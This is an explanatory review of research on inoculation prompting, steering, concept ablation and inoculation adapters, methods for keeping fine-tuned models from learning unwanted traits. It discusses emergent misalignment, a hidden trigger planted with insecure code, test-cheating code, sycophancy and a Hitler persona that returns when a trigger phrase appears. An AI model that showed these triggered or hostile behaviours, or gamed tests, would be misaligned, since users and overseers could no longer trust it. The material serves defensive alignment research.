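Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, though this didn't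 happen in a smaller Qwen model.

The researchers did this through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without seeing any weights or activations. They didn't need to know how strongly each example showed the trait. But when half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, they had to know which were which, because they added the instruction only to the Spanish ones.

A more serious use is against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model hostile or harmful in general. Tan and colleagues produced this effect with three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the general misalignment in all three cases, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

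The method also largely disabled a hidden trigger. The training data contained 6,000 examples of insecure code, each marked with a special sequence, and 6,000 examples of secure code. During training, the researchers told the model that it was evil only when an unusual token appeared. The instruction didn't name the token, and the researchers didn't have to know which examples contained it.

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on four further kinds of flawed data: code that cheated by passing only the visible test, restaurant ratings with a misleading pattern, answers that always agreed with the user, and persuasive but abusive Reddit replies. Suitable instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four cases without much loss of the useful skill. But small changes in wording could matter a great deal. For example, "Behave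 as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against excessive agreement than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

### Why asking for a trait can prevent the model from learning it

Training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. Suppose that before training, a model has a 1% chance of answering in Spanish, or 90% if the prompt tells it to. Standard training on a Spanish answer pushes up the log-odds of Spanish in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's probability of answering in Spanish. This is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.10 with it, so the instruction removes about nine-tenths of the initial push towards Spanish. It doesn't change any push towards capital letters.

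Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a more general account in terms of log-probabilities. If p₀ is the model's probability for an answer y to a prompt x before training, the ideal result of training with rewards is

log p*(y | x) = log p₀(y | x) + (1/β)[log c₁ + log c₂ + …] + K.

Each c is the score of a classifier for one trait that the training rewards, on purpose or by accident. The constant β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point, and K depends only on the prompt. If trait u is unwanted, the term (1/β) log c_u is the part that the model shouldn't learn. Now suppose that an instruction P makes answers with the trait more likely:

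log p₀(y | x, P) − log p₀(y | x) ≈ λ log c_u

To keep the final probabilities p* the same, training only has to supply the remaining (1/β − λ) log c_u, which is zero when λ equals 1/β. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the trait.

The same account covers several other methods. Steering the model towards u during training also raises log p₀ for answers with the trait. Steering away from the trait during training should lower it and make the model learn the trait more strongly. Reward shaping subtracts a probe's or SAE feature's score from the reward, and data filtering removes the examples or words that show the trait.

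To test this, the researchers added unwanted traits to 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's training prompts. The traits included formality, cheerfulness and a habit of bringing up goblins. Inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping all reduced the traits substantially. Filtering individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits, which don't depend on a few particular words.

Other evidence supports the idea that the instruction must make the trait more likely. Tan and colleagues trained a Qwen model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Instructions that relied on such associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned the associations. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training and how well it then prevented the model from learning that behaviour. The two measures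 had correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests.

A fifth test fits less well, because none of the instructions made the Qwen 2 base model cheat on coding problems before training, yet using them in training still reduced cheating. The model may have learned to follow the instructions during training, in which case its earlier behaviour would be a poor guide to their effect.

Another assumption in this account is that what the model learns with the instruction present carries over unchanged when the instruction is removed. If the model instead learns to show the trait only when a prompt resembles the instruction, the trait may look absent in ordinary tests and reappear later.

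### Adding or removing a direction during training

Preventative steering replaces the instruction with a steering vector. The developer adds a vector for the unwanted trait during training, then removes it before anyone uses the model. The vector is in effect a temporary bias that supplies the trait, so training shifts the permanent weights less toward it.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes one or more directions that represent an unwanted concept from every activation while the model trains. The directions can come from an SAE. CAFT also removes them when calculating how to adjust the weights. The model therefore can't use the concept to fit the training data and has to rely on something else. After training, the developer stops removing the directions.

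In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with a new one. They first trained a LoRA adapter on examples that showed only the unwanted trait. They attached it to the model, kept it fixed, and trained a second adapter on the mixed data, then discarded the first. In two variants, trainable gates controlled how strongly the first adapter acted on each token, and in one of these the gates also controlled the second adapter.

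The comparison covered nine pairs of traits, one wanted and one unwanted, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For one pair, the training data gave reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and the model was supposed to learn French without becoming misaligned. If the test measured only the unwanted trait, a method that stopped the model from learning anything would look successful.

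The plain adapter suppressed the unwanted traits most on average, but the models also learned less of the wanted ones than with inoculation prompting or preventative steering. With one gate, the models learned about as much as with preventative steering and showed less of the unwanted trait. CAFT and a method that penalised any change in the model's answers to unrelated questions did worse overall. The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals were wide and the results varied a lot between the nine cases. For several of the older methods, Riché and colleagues reported the best of a few versions, which gave those methods an advantage.

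A control experiment showed that the content of the first adapter matters. A random adapter of the same size made almost no difference. An adapter for an unrelated trait helped in some cases, but much less than the right one.

Three of the nine cases used traits that an instruction couldn't reliably produce in the untrained model. One was hate speech, which the model refused to write. Another was excessive agreement in a base model that followed instructions poorly. The third was a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places, the second by 8, and so on, so that "bon" becomes "iww". The table shows how the methods did in these cases and what each needs during training.

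| Method | What describes the trait | Access during training | Three hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | A written instruction | A fine-tuning service is enough | Among the worst |
| Preventative steering | A steering vector | Activations | Worked in two |
| CAFT | Directions for the concept | Activations and gradients | Slightly better than prompting |
| Inoculation adapters | Examples with only that trait | Weights | Worked in all three |

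In the cipher case, the training data contained only encoded French. With any of the three kinds of inoculation adapter, the model learned to write ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher.

The examples for the first adapter don't have to match the main training data. Adapters trained on a different collection of texts worked about as well as adapters trained on the same questions, so a developer could train one for a common fault and reuse it.

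### Traits that come back

Inoculation can leave a model with a trait that appears when a trigger is present. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that leads a model to take on Hitler's persona, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When they used the same instruction after training, the model identified itself as Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% of the time without inoculation. The two instructions they tested gave quite different results, so they present this as a possible outcome, not a typical one.

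Prompts other than the original instruction can also trigger the trait. After inoculation, Riché and colleagues tested models with prompts that shared the instruction's structure or keywords but didn't ask for the trait. Even the direct negation, "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", could bring the misalignment back. In three test cases, they found no new triggers of this kind with the plain inoculation adapter. The version with one gate had a few weak triggers, and the version with two gates had several clear ones, though these were still weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

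One reason for the difference may be that the first adapter is no longer there to act as a trigger, whereas any user can type something like the old instruction. An automated auditor also searched for harmful prompts in open conversation and found no new triggers in the models trained with a plain or singly gated adapter. It held only 20 conversations with each model, so this is weak evidence that none exist.

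Inoculation prompting may still be worth using. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in the kind of reinforcement learning used for real products. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for the triggers, which is to add a small set of clean examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one in varied contexts. This reduced the unwanted behaviour further than ordinary inoculation and kept more of the wanted behaviour. Another version makes the unwanted behaviour appear only when a chosen password is present. Both versions need someone to identify some clean examples, so they require a little of the labelling that inoculation avoids.

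### Building the concepts into the model

A developer who trains a model from the start can make steering part of its design. Steerling-8B, the model from the medical triage study, has a layer of named concepts between its main network and its output scores. In simplified form, the final activation is

h = c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + r,

where each c is the value of a concept, e is that concept's direction, and r is everything that the concepts don't cover. The score for a word y is h·W_y, where W_y is the word's row in the unembedding. Raising concept k by δ therefore changes the score by exactly δ(eₖ·W_y). Someone who steers an ordinary model in a middle layer can't calculate the effect this way, because all the later layers process the change first.

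The model has to learn what each concept means, so its training data needs labels. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the interpretability company Guide Labs describes software that reduced hundreds of millions of descriptive tags to over 33,000 concepts. An automatic labeller then applied these concepts to more than a trillion tokens of text, one passage at a time. As with tagged training data, training requires the feature values for each input.

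The design reduces performance less than one might expect. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing power, the performance lost by adding concepts stayed roughly constant as models grew, and larger models recognised the concepts better. The concept layer makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters.

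An exact formula for the next word's score still doesn't guarantee useful control over a whole answer. In the triage study, changing Steerling-8B's hazard concepts corrected no more missed emergencies than changing random ones did. The values of c also exist only inside the running model. A company that hosts such a model could let customers set them with each request, just as many services let them set the length of an answer. Until it does, a customer who can only send text has no more access to the concepts than to the activations of an ordinary model.
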